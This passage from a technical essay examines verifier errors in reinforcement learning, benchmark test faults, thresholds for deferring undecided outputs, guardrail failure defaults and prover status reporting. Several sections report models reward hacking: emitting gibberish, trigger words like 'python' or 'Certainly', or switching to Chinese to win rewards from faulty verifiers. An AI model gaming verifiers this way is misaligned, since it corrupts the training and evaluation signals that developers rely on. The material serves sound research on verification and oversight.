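About 95% of the net gain came from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions that Xu and colleagues chose because the answers are hard to verify. They also trained on questions that had produced false rejections, so the gain on ordinary training data might be smaller.

Huang and colleagues got similar gains, 2.3 points in maths and 3.6 in science, by adding a language model to a matcher. But when they used a verifier that they had fine-tuned to recognise more correct answers, the model in training learned to earn rewards by answering with a single bracket or a long string of gibberish. After training on science questions with this verifier, the model scored 35.9% on a science benchmark, down from 36.4% before training.

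### Good enough or destructive?

Two papers from 2026 seem to contradict each other. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye) found that training could tolerate many errors, while *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang) argues that noisy data damages training.

Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems. For each group of answers, they reversed all the test results with probability p. Reversal turns each advantage A into −A, so the expected advantage is (1 − p)A − pA = (1 − 2p)A. This is the formula above with a = b = p. At p = 20%, the trained model's average score was within one percentage point of the score after error-free training, and at 30% it was about two points lower. Both differences were smaller than the uncertainty. At 20%, the 95% interval ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a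 gain of 1.8.

Other errors in the same study did more damage. Reversing results for individual answers or tests, instead of whole groups, lowered scores by three to five points at an error rate of only 10%, though the researchers ran few repetitions. They also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether the code would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 for real tests.

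Zhu and Kang studied a different kind of error. According to Gupta and Joshi, they replaced reference answers with wrong answers the model had produced. Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

The formula may explain why this is worse than random noise. On a question with such a reference, the verifier rejects every correct answer, so b = 1. It also accepts a mistake that the model tends to make, so a is above 0 and J = −a is negative. Training on that question therefore reinforces the mistake.

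The most damaging errors are those a model can learn to trigger. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues on arithmetic tasks, in which the verifier accepted wrong answers containing the word "python". Accuracy after training was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean verifier. When the verifier instead accepted wrong answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did no such harm, because using it didn't earn enough reward.

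When the verifier has an exploitable error, a rises during training. Few wrong answers contain "python" at first, so a is close to 0. Rewarding these answers makes the word more common, until nearly all wrong answers contain it and a is close to 1. J is then zero or negative, however good the verifier looked before training.

A model earns no reward when the checker rejects a correct answer, but it can learn to avoid these rejections. In one case that Gupta and Joshi cite, a model began answering in Chinese because the checker rejected answers in English. Such a change can restore the reward without improving the mathematics.

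The kind of error therefore explains most of the disagreement. Random errors mostly slow learning, exploitable ones can stop or reverse it, and wrong references that the model can't manipulate fall in between. Some results still don't fit this explanation. Gupta and Joshi report that with rewards reversed for 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.02% on MATH-500, against 75.85% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, so other models may tolerate less noise than the literature suggests.

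Averages can also hide errors on particular tasks. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied training with weak test suites, which accept code that stricter tests reject. The weak tests did little harm to average accuracy, but close to half of the extra reward went to code with real bugs, and that code was concentrated on certain tasks. Gupta and Joshi note that only about half of the disputed programs were wrong on inspection, so the stricter tests had also rejected a good deal of correct code.

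### Learning only from rejections

Some checks, such as the example tests published with a programming problem, can show that an output is wrong but not that it is right. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, measured how reliable these tests were on three coding benchmarks. Every program that the example tests rejected was wrong, but so were 20% to 67% of those they accepted. When a language model searched maths solutions for errors, about 96% of the solutions it rejected were wrong, as were about 45% of those it accepted.

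Ordinary training would reward all the accepted answers, including the wrong ones. Xu and colleagues' method, NOPO, instead treats accepted answers as unlabelled:

1. The model writes 16 answers to a question, and the verifier checks them.
2. Training makes each rejected answer less likely. The push weakens once the answer is well below its probability in the original model.
3. NOPO multiplies the push by the share of the 16 answers that the verifier accepted. If four passed, the factor is 1/4. If none passed, NOPO skips the question, because suppressing every answer gives the model no indication of what to write instead.

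The results depend on how many attempts the trained model gets. On CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems, Qwen3-4B solved the following shares of problems:

| Training | One attempt | At least one of 16 correct | At least one of 512 correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 25.04% | 41.18% | 51.05% |
| GRPO | 37.23% | 43.75% | 48.54% |
| NOPO | 26.87% | 50.47% | 66.95% |

GRPO is much better for a system that shows the user its first answer, while NOPO is better for one that generates many answers and can pick out a correct one.

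NOPO relies on rejections being trustworthy. It would work badly with a theorem prover, because it would suppress correct answers that the prover failed to prove. Xu and colleagues consider rejections by example tests reliable "by construction", which assumes that every correct program passes those tests.

### Why the training record can't reveal the errors

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that a developer can't, in general, find a verifier's false acceptances by studying only the record of the training run. The record contains all the questions, answers and rewards, along with the model's parameters and probabilities, but no other information about correctness. They assume that the verifier never rejects a correct answer.

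Suppose every accepted answer is correct in one world and some are wrong in another, but the verifier gives the same rewards in both. Training then proceeds in the same way and produces records with the same probabilities, so no program that uses only the record can distinguish the two worlds. For the same reason, no such program can reliably identify the wrong answers, even given that some exist. A training correction based only on the record also can't guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking the loss of correct answers.

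The same argument applies to false rejections. The rewards and the record are the same whether all the rejected answers are wrong or some are correct. Finding the errors takes outside information, such as the rechecking that found 87,000 correct answers among Prime Verifier's rejections. Moya and colleagues audit some of the accepted answers to learn whether they are correct. In their experiments, a training correction based on these partial audits reduced accepted errors and increased correct answers.

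### Tests that reject correct code

False rejections also distort benchmark scores. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 software tasks from open-source projects. A model receives a description of a problem and changes the code, and it succeeds if the changed code passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task.

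They found serious faults in the tests, the description or both in 59.4% of the audited tasks:

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests demand a particular implementation | 35.5% | The tests import a function called get_annotation, a name the description never mentions |
| Tests demand something the description leaves out | 18.8% | The original code change fixed three problems and the tests cover them all, but the description mentions only one |
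| Other | 5.1% | |

In the first example, a model can fix the problem and still fail every test, because the test file stops with an error when it can't find the function. The second kind of test rejects code that meets every requirement in the description.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI chose, which were ones o3 often failed. It amounts to 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could pass any of those, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so much of the remaining gap to 100% may have come from the benchmark rather than the models.

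GPT-5.2 still solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorised the parameter from the project's release notes. Unfair tests can thus favour models whose training data included the solutions. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended that other developers do the same.

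### Repeated work and human review

When a verifier rejects an output, a pipeline often prompts the model to try again. If a share s of attempts are correct, and the verifier rejects all incorrect attempts and a share b of correct ones, the pipeline needs 1/(s(1 − b)) attempts on average to get an accepted output. With s = 80%, that is 1.25 attempts if there are no false rejections, 1.45 if b is 14%, and about 3.6 if b is 65%.

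These figures are based on the assumption that errors are independent, but often they aren't. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of groups of eight answers to the same question, in which the correlation between verifier failures was 0.53, compared with 0 for independent failures. For example, if the matcher can't parse answers in degrees, a model that keeps answering in degrees will keep failing. Using a different verifier or asking for the answer in radians would make more sense than repeating the same attempt.

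Sending rejected outputs to people is safer but expensive. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 900 are correct, and the verifier rejects every wrong output and 10% of the correct ones. Reviewers receive 100 wrong outputs and 90 correct ones. If the model improves until 990 outputs are correct, they receive 10 wrong outputs and 99 correct ones. The queue is shorter, but about nine in ten items are now false alarms, and a reviewer who gets used to approving them may miss the real errors.

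Checking the verifier also requires human reviewers. When OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks, for a total of about 5,100 reviews. The 2026 audit required at least 828 more reviews, and it covered little more than a quarter of the tasks that had passed the first round.

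## What to do with an undecided output

When neither search succeeds, the pipeline must still accept the output, reject it, or defer the decision. Deferring means doing more work on the output before choosing, for example by asking a person. The best action depends on how likely the output is to be correct and how serious each mistake would be.

### Two thresholds

Let p be the probability that the output is correct. Suppose that accepting a wrong output costs A, rejecting a correct one costs R, and deferring costs D in either case. On average, accepting costs (1 − p)A, rejecting costs pR and deferring costs D. Comparing these gives the rule:

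1. Accepting is cheaper than deferring if (1 − p)A < D, which means p > 1 − D/A.
2. Rejecting is cheaper than deferring if pR < D, which means p < D/R.
3. Deferring is best between these thresholds. They leave a gap only if D/R < 1 − D/A, which means D < AR/(A + R).
4. If deferring costs more than that, the pipeline should accept the output if p > A/(A + R) and reject it otherwise.

For example, if A = 100, R = 10 and D = 2, the pipeline should reject below 0.20, accept above 0.98 and defer in between. With these values of A and R, deferring is worth considering as long as D is less than about 9.1.

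The rule goes back to *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970), which concerns pattern recognition systems that may decline to classify an input. Chow calls this "reject", and it corresponds to deferring here. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a two-class version, with a penalty of 1 for either kind of mistake and c for declining. The thresholds are then c and 1 − c, and declining makes sense only if c is below 1/2.

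In Lahiri's experiment on Python programs, a program without a proof had a 24% chance of being correct if half of all the programs were correct, and a 74% chance if 90% were. With the costs above, accepting such a program would cost 76 on average in the first case and 26 in the second, while rejecting it would cost 2.4 and 7.4. Deferring costs 2, so the pipeline should defer in both cases. The margin is small in the first case, where rejecting would be the better choice if deferring cost 3.

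Applying the rule to the experiment's other results gives the following chances and actions:

| Result | If half of the programs are correct | If nine in ten are correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refutation found | 11%: reject | 53%: defer |
| No proof found | 24%: defer | 74%: defer |
| Neither found | 33%: defer | 82%: defer |
| Proof found | 94%: defer | 99%: accept |

If half of the programs are buggy, even a proof doesn't justify accepting a program. About 6.5% of the proved programs are wrong, mostly because the agent wrote preconditions that were too strict, so accepting a proved program leads to an average loss of 6.5.

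### Uncertain probabilities and limited reviewers

According to *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018), Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exact, which is impossible in practice. But *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out that the decision depends only on the range in which p falls. In the example, a developer who knows that p is between 0.3 and 0.9 knows enough to defer.

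Small errors near a threshold also do little harm, because the two actions have almost the same expected loss there. Lahiri's sample had only 103 correct programs, so the 24% figure could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 29%. At 18%, rejecting would be the better choice, but it would reduce the expected loss by only 0.2.

Using the average for every type of program can do more harm. The pipeline should reject unproven programs that pass a function as an argument, where the chance of being correct was only 13%, and defer those with hard-to-model library functions, where it was 46%. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) similarly suggests setting a separate threshold for each class when probabilities are misestimated.

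The rule also treats D as fixed, although reviewers have limited time. Pietraszek's *Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers using ROC Analysis* therefore includes a version with a cap on abstentions. Under such a cap, reviews should go to the outputs where they save the most. With A = 100 and R = 10, the saving is greatest at p = 0.91, where accepting and rejecting have the same expected loss. Reviewing an output with a 74% chance of being correct saves 5.4, compared with 0.4 for an output with a 24% chance.

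Reviewers also make mistakes. If they approve 5% of the wrong outputs they see, the expected loss from deferring rises by 5(1 − p). When p is 24%, the loss rises to 5.8, so the pipeline should reject the output. When p is 74%, it rises to 3.3, and deferring is still the best choice.

If nobody can quantify the loss from deferring, a developer can limit the average loss from mistakes among the outputs that get a verdict, then give as many verdicts as possible within that limit. *On discriminative learning of prediction uncertainty* also credits this approach to Pietraszek.

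### Failing closed or failing open

Pipelines that can't defer, or can't estimate p when a check breaks, need a default. Saltzer and Schroeder made the classic case for failing closed in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Their principle of "fail-safe defaults" was that a system should refuse access to stored information unless it finds a reason to permit it.

They gave two reasons for refusing by default. Designers of a large system will give some cases too little thought, and refusing is safer in those cases. Mistakes are also easier to notice. A faulty mechanism for granting permission tends to refuse people who should have access, and they complain, while a faulty mechanism for excluding people tends to let them in, which may go unnoticed.

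Suppose a chatbot's answers go through a verifier, and an update breaks the translation step, so the verifier can no longer prove or refute anything. If the pipeline releases only proved answers, users stop getting answers and somebody investigates. If it releases everything except refuted answers, the chatbot seems to work normally while no answer gets a real check. An attacker could also exploit this second policy by making a false claim so complicated that the verifier times out.

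The argument about noticing mistakes is weaker in training, where no user complains when a matcher gives a correct answer a reward of zero. Failing closed can therefore be as hard to notice as failing open.

Failing closed can also withhold most correct answers. When Amazon's policy checker required all three translations to agree, it approved only about 15% of correct answers. Sending the rest to reviewers could create a queue that nobody has time to read carefully, and attackers can clog that queue by submitting hard claims. Saltzer and Schroeder themselves count keeping authorised users from information, or "denial of use", as a security violation.

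People may also switch off a check that blocks too much of their work. Suppose a strict check catches 99% of errors but a third of users disable it, while a looser check catches 80% and everyone keeps it on. If all users meet errors equally often, the strict check catches only 66% of errors overall. Saltzer and Schroeder list ease of use among their principles because protection works only if people routinely apply it. They write that their principles "do not represent absolute rules" and "serve best as warnings".

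If the only choices are to accept or reject, rejecting an undecided output (failing closed) does less harm on average when p, the probability that the output is correct, is below A/(A + R). Here A is the harm from accepting a wrong output and R is the harm from rejecting a correct one. The threshold is 91% if A is ten times R, and 50% if they are equal. Failing closed therefore suits actions that are hard to undo, such as payments or deleting files, and systems that attackers can reach. Accepting undecided outputs (failing open) suits drafts and suggestions that someone will check anyway, especially if most undecided outputs are correct and delays are harmful.

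### More time, another prover or a weaker claim

Before accepting or rejecting an undecided output, a pipeline can often try something that takes less effort than asking a person. If an extra attempt would settle the output with probability q, and deferring it would take effort D, the attempt is worthwhile if it takes at most qD.

A larger budget is the simplest option, but its value can fall quickly. In the Quokka experiment on C programs, raising the limit from 500 to 1,200 seconds solved 33% of the remaining programs. With D = 2, that extra time would have been worth up to 0.65 per program. Raising it again to 1,800 seconds solved only 2% of those still left, which would have been worth less than 0.04 per program.

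A second prover is a better choice when the first uses a method that doesn't suit the problem. For example, PROTON proved termination for three programs that RAINFALL had left undecided. But if both provers receive the same faulty translation, the second won't correct the error.

The pipeline can also replace the claim with a weaker one it can prove. The weak prover from the first section can't settle whether n² + n + 41 is prime for every n, but its forty tests prove the claim for n from 0 to 39. In the parental-leave example, when the employee hasn't stated their length of service, the chatbot can say they are eligible if they work full-time and have more than 12 months' service. This is useful only if the weaker claim still answers the user's question. The pipeline must also change the text it releases, because a proof of the weaker claim doesn't support the original wording.

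If no weaker claim will do, the pipeline can release the original claim with a caveat. This lowers A if readers then check the claim before relying on it. A caveat is a poor choice if readers can't check the claim or tend to ignore warnings, or if another program uses the output and discards the caveat.

Human review is usually the most expensive option, but it may be the only one that helps when the policy is ambiguous or a fact is missing.

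### What libraries do when a check breaks

Developers may never make this choice, because their software library has a default. OpenAI's Guardrails for Python checks a model's inputs and outputs, and sets a flag called a tripwire if it finds a violation. According to OpenAI's *Quickstart*, if a check can't run, for example because someone mistyped a model's name, "the system continues passing back tripwire_triggered=False". A check that runs and finds nothing wrong returns the same value.

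OpenAI calls this default "Fail-Safe Mode", although it is the opposite of what Saltzer and Schroeder meant by "fail-safe". To stop the program when a check breaks, a developer has to turn on "Fail-Secure Mode" by setting raise_guardrail_errors to True. The default mode still records the failure in each result's execution_failed field, but an application that looks only at the tripwire will treat a broken check as a pass.

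Mend's *Error handling* describes a guardrails library with the same default, in which an execution error "is not treated as a safety violation". This is reasonable because a crash is not evidence of a violation. However, an application that needs to know whether the check ran has to read both fields, since a crash doesn't show that the output is safe.

Libraries that score mathematical answers often have the opposite default. Hugging Face's *Math-Verify*, for example, tests whether a model's answer is equivalent to a reference answer. According to its *Releases*, version 0.8.0 added a setting to "optionally propagate internal exceptions". If developers don't turn it on, the library records errors only in its debug log, which many programs don't display.

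*MathRubric* documents a scoring tool, built on Math-Verify, that gives an equivalent answer 1.0 and any other answer 0.0. The tool also returns 0.0 if the comparison takes longer than five seconds, so a correct answer that is slow to check gets the same score as a wrong one, and only the debug log records the difference.

Switching off the time limit can leave nothing to stop a slow comparison. This happened in verl, a library for training language models. Math-Verify's timer works only in a program's main thread, and verl called it from other threads, which caused an error. The first fix was to disable the timer. A later proposal was to run each comparison in a separate process, with a default limit of 30 seconds.

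During training, a pipeline could exclude timeouts instead of scoring them as zero, which would avoid penalising correct answers that are slow to check. But wrong answers that time out would also escape the penalty, and training might then shift the model towards answers that are hard to check. A developer could recheck a sample of the timeouts to find out which problem is larger.

QWED, an open-source checker for AI output, is meant to fail closed, so that "a claim it cannot check should not be reported as verified". But its developers list known exceptions, including in the part of the program that checks logic.

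In their study of program specifications, Yang and colleagues describe failed proofs as inconclusive, but they also had to choose a default for slow runs. To create examples of wrong behaviour, they ran deliberately altered programs and treated any run longer than one second as an error. A slow program isn't necessarily faulty, but this rule probably did little harm because they used it to generate test cases, not to prove anything. They still obtained the ten wrong input-output pairs they wanted for each task.

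More importantly, the study counts a failed proof against a specification in the first stage and in its favour in the second. A specification passes the first stage only if the model proves that it accepts every correct pair, but it passes the second unless the model proves that it accepts a wrong pair.

Across the six models, all 107 AI-written specifications that passed the first stage also passed the second. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the correct pairs had already ruled out specifications that were too permissive. That may be true, but a model that failed to detect or prove a wrong acceptance would produce the same result.

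### Scoring rules that make "unknown" worthwhile

Whether a verifier or a language model benefits from abstaining depends on how it is scored. In the software verification competition SV-COMP, an "unknown" earns no points, and the *Call for Participation* defines "unknown" to include crashes, timeouts and running out of memory. Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*, report that the competition still scores termination with the points described earlier, and scores other properties the same way. Answering that a program satisfies the property earns 2 points if correct and loses 32 if wrong, while answering that it violates the property earns 1 if correct and loses 16 if wrong.

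If a verifier has probability c of being right when it answers "satisfies", its expected score is 2c − 32(1 − c). This is above zero only if c > 32/34, or about 94.1%. For "violates", the expected score is c − 16(1 − c), which gives the same threshold, since 16/17 = 32/34. If neither answer reaches that probability, "unknown" is the best choice.

The threshold rises if a right answer may not earn its points. In many categories, an answer earns points only if another tool confirms its witness, which is the evidence for the answer. If a share w of the right "violates" answers are confirmed, the threshold becomes 16/(16 + w). In the termination experiment described earlier, only 41.4% of GPT-5's correct reports of non-termination had a valid witness. At that rate, the confidence threshold for reporting non-termination would be 97.5%.

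Many tests instead give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only help. OpenAI researchers argued in 2025 that such tests encourage language models to guess, and that this is one reason the models state falsehoods with confidence.

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and does no better than chance on the other 40. With one point per correct answer, it scores 60 if it abstains on those 40 and about 80 if it guesses. If each wrong answer subtracts 16 points, guessing gives about 80 − 20 × 16 = −240, while abstaining still gives 60.

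The two kinds of scoring also rank Lahiri's methods differently. The language-model judge answered for all 206 programs and was right about 148 of them. The Dafny pipeline was right about 118, wrong about 10 and undecided on 78. Counting only right answers would favour the judge, but under SV-COMP's scoring the judge would get −765 points and the pipeline −35, assuming that every right answer earned its points.

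The pipeline would therefore score below a program that always answered "unknown". Its proofs would earn 14 points, but its refutations would lose 49, even though 89% of them were right. *Neuro-Formal Verification* aims for an accuracy of about 99.99%, far above the threshold.

A test designer can choose the penalty for a wrong answer to suit the intended use. If a right answer earns 1 point and "unknown" earns nothing, a penalty of t/(1 − t) makes answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above t. For a threshold of 80%, the penalty is 4 points. The pipeline in the first example should accept an output at 98%, which corresponds to a penalty of 49 points.

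## How to report a verdict

The right action for an undecided output depends on why it is undecided, so the verifier has to report the reason. Developers of theorem provers met this problem early, because provers usually run inside larger systems that must act on their output. Sutcliffe complained in 2008 that these messages varied widely. One prover might print only "yes". Another might print "unsatisfiable" for a claim that follows from the premises, because it negates the claim and shows that the negation contradicts the premises. A program that took "unsatisfiable" as a verdict on the claim would reject a claim that the prover had proved.

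### Status values for provers

Sutcliffe's SZS statuses give each kind of result a fixed name. The current list is the *SZS Ontology* from TPTP, a project that maintains a large library of test problems for theorem provers.

Three of these verdicts appeared in the first section: Theorem (the premises entail the claim), CounterTheorem (they contradict it) and NoConsequence (they leave it open). ContradictoryAxioms means that no scenario satisfies all the premises. CounterSatisfiable means that in at least one scenario the premises hold and the claim is false. It therefore covers every case of NoConsequence, and every case of CounterTheorem with consistent premises.

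Sutcliffe recommended two statuses for everyday use, Theorem and CounterSatisfiable, to which TPTP has since added ContradictoryAxioms. Under the parental-leave rule, full-time work and more than 12 months' service imply eligibility. For a full-time employee with six months' service, a prover that uses these statuses reports CounterSatisfiable for both "eligible" and "not eligible". Anyone who read CounterSatisfiable as "false" would have to reject both claims.

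A second run on the negation recovers the precise status, provided that both runs finish:

| Status of the claim | Status of its negation | Precise status | Example for a full-time employee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theorem | CounterSatisfiable | Theorem, with consistent premises | "Eligible" at 18 months |
| CounterSatisfiable | Theorem | CounterTheorem | "Not eligible" at 18 months |
| CounterSatisfiable | CounterSatisfiable | NoConsequence | "Not eligible" at 6 months |
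| Theorem | Theorem | ContradictoryAxioms | Any claim, if the premises also make the employee part-time |

Such definitions are easy to get wrong. Sutcliffe wrote them as axioms and used provers to determine how 19 of the statuses relate, with 60 seconds per attempt. This exposed three errors in the definitions and four wrong links between statuses. The provers established no relationship for two of the 342 ordered pairs, although Sutcliffe noted that a suitable example would settle both.

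### When the search stops without a result

Each of the "no-success" statuses suggests a different next step. After Timeout, a longer run may help. GaveUp means the prover stopped on its own, often because its method is incomplete, so another prover is more likely to help than more time. Error means something broke and needs fixing. A prover can add a short explanation to the status line, such as that it could not convert the problem into the form it needs.

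TPTP's current list also separates running out of processor time from running out of time on the clock. On a busy machine, a prover may get little processor time in five seconds, so the same run might succeed if repeated.

When a system has to proceed as if it had a result, it can use the list's value Assumed(U,S), where S is the assumed result and U is the reason the real one is unknown. Suppose the weak prover from the first section times out on "n squared plus n is even for every n". A pipeline that treats timeouts as false would record Assumed(Timeout, CounterTheorem), and one that treats them as true would record Assumed(Timeout, Theorem). Either way, a later reader can see that nobody proved or refuted the claim. The scoring tool that gives 0.0 to answers that are slow to check makes the first assumption without showing it in the score.

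A pipeline that only blocks the output doesn't need to label the claim true or false. It can record Timeout as the status and "blocked" as the action.

### Crashes and wrong statuses in Z3

In May 2026, the developers of the SMT solver Z3 were adding a front end, a component that reads problems in TPTP's format and prints SZS statuses. Z3's *TPTP Integration Test Report* (2026), which a coding agent wrote for the project's repository, gives results for 500 problems with known answers and a limit of five seconds each:

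| Result | Problems |
| --- | --- |
| Correct status | 219 |
| Wrong status | 15 |
| Input not accepted, or another error | 203 |
| Crash when the time limit expired | 38 |
| Process killed at the time limit | 25 |

The 38 crashes should have been reported as Timeouts. Z3 raised an internal error when the limit expired, the front end didn't catch it, and the process died without printing a status. A pipeline that detected only that the process had died would record Error, and somebody might look for a fault in the input when the solver needed more time. The change history of Z3 (2026) lists a fix to the timeout handler on 14 May.

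The 15 wrong statuses are more dangerous, because they look like ordinary results. The report names four of them, all theorems that Z3 reported as CounterSatisfiable. The agent suspected Z3's reasoning about "for all" statements, but a change made the next day suggests that the translation was at fault. In TPTP's format, the premise p(X) means that everything has the property p. According to Z3's *TPTP frontend*, the new component had read X as the name of one object. The premise then no longer implied p(a), and Z3 could find a scenario in which X has the property and a doesn't. The change note calls this the main cause of wrong results, though it doesn't list the 15 problems.

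Other translation faults had similar effects. In an earlier run of the test, Z3 reported "2 is less than 3" as CounterSatisfiable because the front end had treated "less than" as a relation with no fixed meaning. Nachmanson (2026), in *tptp*, fixed a case where Z3 couldn't prove b = a from "everything equals a" because the front end had turned the two occurrences of a into unrelated symbols.

Each fault removed information that the proof needed. Weaker premises allow more scenarios, so they can change a problem's status from Theorem to CounterSatisfiable but never the reverse. Z3's search could therefore work correctly and still return the wrong status for the original problem. A person who looked at the countermodel for "2 is less than 3" would have spotted the fault at once, which is a good reason to report certificates along with statuses.

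About 6% of the definite statuses (15 of 234) were wrong. That rate applies to an unfinished front end, not to Z3 in general. Z3 has a recurring test that runs 500 random problems and compares each status with the known one. The test can catch misreports like these, but only on problems with recorded answers.

### The seven findings of Amazon's policy checker

The SZS statuses assume that the prover starts with a formula. Amazon's leave-policy checker starts with English, so it also needs findings for text that it can't translate reliably. AWS documents seven findings:

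| Finding | Closest SZS status | Evidence returned | Recommended action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VALID | Theorem | Supporting rules and a scenario in which the claim is true | Show the answer, after checking for untranslated parts |
| INVALID | CounterTheorem | The rules that the claim violates | Rewrite or block the answer |
| SATISFIABLE | NoConsequence | One scenario with the claim true and one with it false | Add the missing conditions, ask the user, or add a caveat |
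| IMPOSSIBLE | ContradictoryAxioms | The premises and any conflicting rules | Ask the user to clarify, or repair the policy |
| TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS | None | Up to two competing translations, with scenarios that show how they differ | Ask the user, or improve the descriptions of the variables |
| TOO_COMPLEX | ResourceOut (a limit ran out) | None | Split the input, or tell the user that the check could not verify the answer |
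| NO_TRANSLATIONS | None | None | Add variables if the text is relevant; otherwise treat it as off-topic |

AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* gives "Can they take leave?" as an example of an ambiguous input, because it's unclear who "they" refers to.

For a full-time employee with 18 months' service, the claim "you are not eligible" is INVALID. At six months it is only SATISFIABLE, because the rule states only when an employee is eligible. AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* includes a second rule that full-time employees with 12 months' service or less are not eligible. Adding this rule to the policy makes the claim VALID at six months. Neither rule covers part-time employees, so their case remains open.

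The guide offers this second rule as a repair for a policy that wrongly grants leave to every full-time employee. Adding it without deleting the faulty rule would make the two conflict for a full-time employee with six months' service. One rule would imply eligibility and the other would rule it out, so the finding would be IMPOSSIBLE. The same guide uses a very similar pair of rules to illustrate a conflict. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announces tools that automate some of this repair work and acknowledges that the quality of the results depends on the policy.

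Asking the user resolves a SATISFIABLE finding only if the two scenarios differ in a fact the user can supply, such as length of service. For an employee with six months of service, the scenarios can agree on every fact and differ only in whether the employee is eligible. In that case, the question should go to whoever maintains the policy.

### How a "valid" answer can contain unchecked claims

A VALID finding covers only the parts of the text that the checker translated. AWS gives the example of a student who writes, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake, the finding may be VALID, with "fake doctor's note" listed as an untranslated premise.

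In the earlier example, "You are eligible, and the leave is paid", the policy has no variable for pay. The checker returns VALID for the first half, lists the second half as an untranslated claim, and adds a NO_TRANSLATIONS finding.

An application usually wants one result for the whole answer, and AWS recommends taking the worst finding. Its documented order, from worst to best, is TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS, IMPOSSIBLE, INVALID, SATISFIABLE, VALID. That list omits TOO_COMPLEX and NO_TRANSLATIONS, but the sample code in AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* ranks TOO_COMPLEX equal to the worst finding and NO_TRANSLATIONS as better than VALID. The overall result for the reply about paid leave is therefore "valid", and the claim about pay reaches the user unchecked unless the application also reads the list of untranslated claims.

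Taking the worst finding as the overall result can also hide a refutation. If one claim is INVALID and the translation of another is ambiguous, the overall result is TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS. The application may then ask the user a question even though it already has grounds to reject part of the answer. It should keep the separate findings and act on the refuted claim first.

Sometimes the check doesn't run at all. In AWS's Converse interface, developers have to mark the text they want checked. If they forget, the request still succeeds, but the usage counter automatedReasoningPolicyUnits is 0, which shows that the check never ran. An application that reads the counter can record this as NotTried, a status from the SZS list.

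### A minimal verdict record

A record should let somebody who didn't see the check choose the next step. A field therefore belongs in it if two outputs that match in every other field could need different treatment. The failures above suggest seven fields. The last column fills them in for an invented case, in which a chatbot tells a full-time employee with six months' service, "You are not eligible for parental leave, but you can take unpaid leave":

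| Field | Why the record needs it | Entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verdict | "Not proved" could mean several things | Underdetermined |
| Certificate | A reader can check the verdict without a new search | Full-time, 6 months, eligible; full-time, 6 months, not eligible |
| Part covered | The verdict may apply to only half of the answer | Covered: "You are not eligible for parental leave". Not covered: "you can take unpaid leave" |
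| Translation status | A correct search may have used the wrong formula | isFullTime = true, tenureMonths = 6, eligibleForParentalLeave = false; three of three models agreed; no human review |
| Searches and budgets | A failed search means little if it was short | One search for a proof and one for a refutation, with 5 seconds for each |
| Reason for stopping | More time helps only if time ran out | Both searches finished and found countermodels |
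| Action taken | A default can look like a finding | Withheld the answer by default; sent the eligibility rule to the HR department |

The record also needs the text itself and the versions of the policy and the checker, so that somebody can repeat the check.

If both searches had timed out, the verdict would be "undecided", the certificate "none" and the reason "time limit". A longer run would then be worth considering.

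AWS's guide includes a sample log entry with the question, the answer, the result, the translated premises and claims, the supporting rules and the action taken. The entry has no field for untranslated text, agreement between the translations or time limits. In that format, the reply about paid leave would be logged as "valid" and "served_response", the same as an answer that the checker had covered in full.

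### When to add a probability

Some verdicts don't need a probability. For example, anyone can check that n = 40 refutes the claim about primes. A probability is useful when the record doesn't settle what to do, as with a timeout, a verdict that depends on an unreviewed translation, or a language model's judgement. The thresholds for accepting, rejecting and deferring also require a probability. It should accompany the verdict, not replace it, because the next step depends on the verdict too. "Undecided, 74%" might justify a longer search, while "proved, 74%" might justify a closer look at the translation.

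Probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the outputs are correct. For example, about 70% of outputs given a 70% probability should be correct. AWS's "confidence" score is only the share of translation models that agree. It is not a calibrated probability, because the models can all make the same mistake.

The test of Amazon's checker by An and colleagues, described earlier, gives an idea of what full agreement is worth. When all three translations had to support an approval, 169 of the 179 approved answers (94%) were correct. That figure depends on the mix of answers, about two thirds of which were correct. Bayes' rule, used earlier for missing proofs, adjusts it for a different mix:

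odds after the verdict = odds before the verdict × r / f

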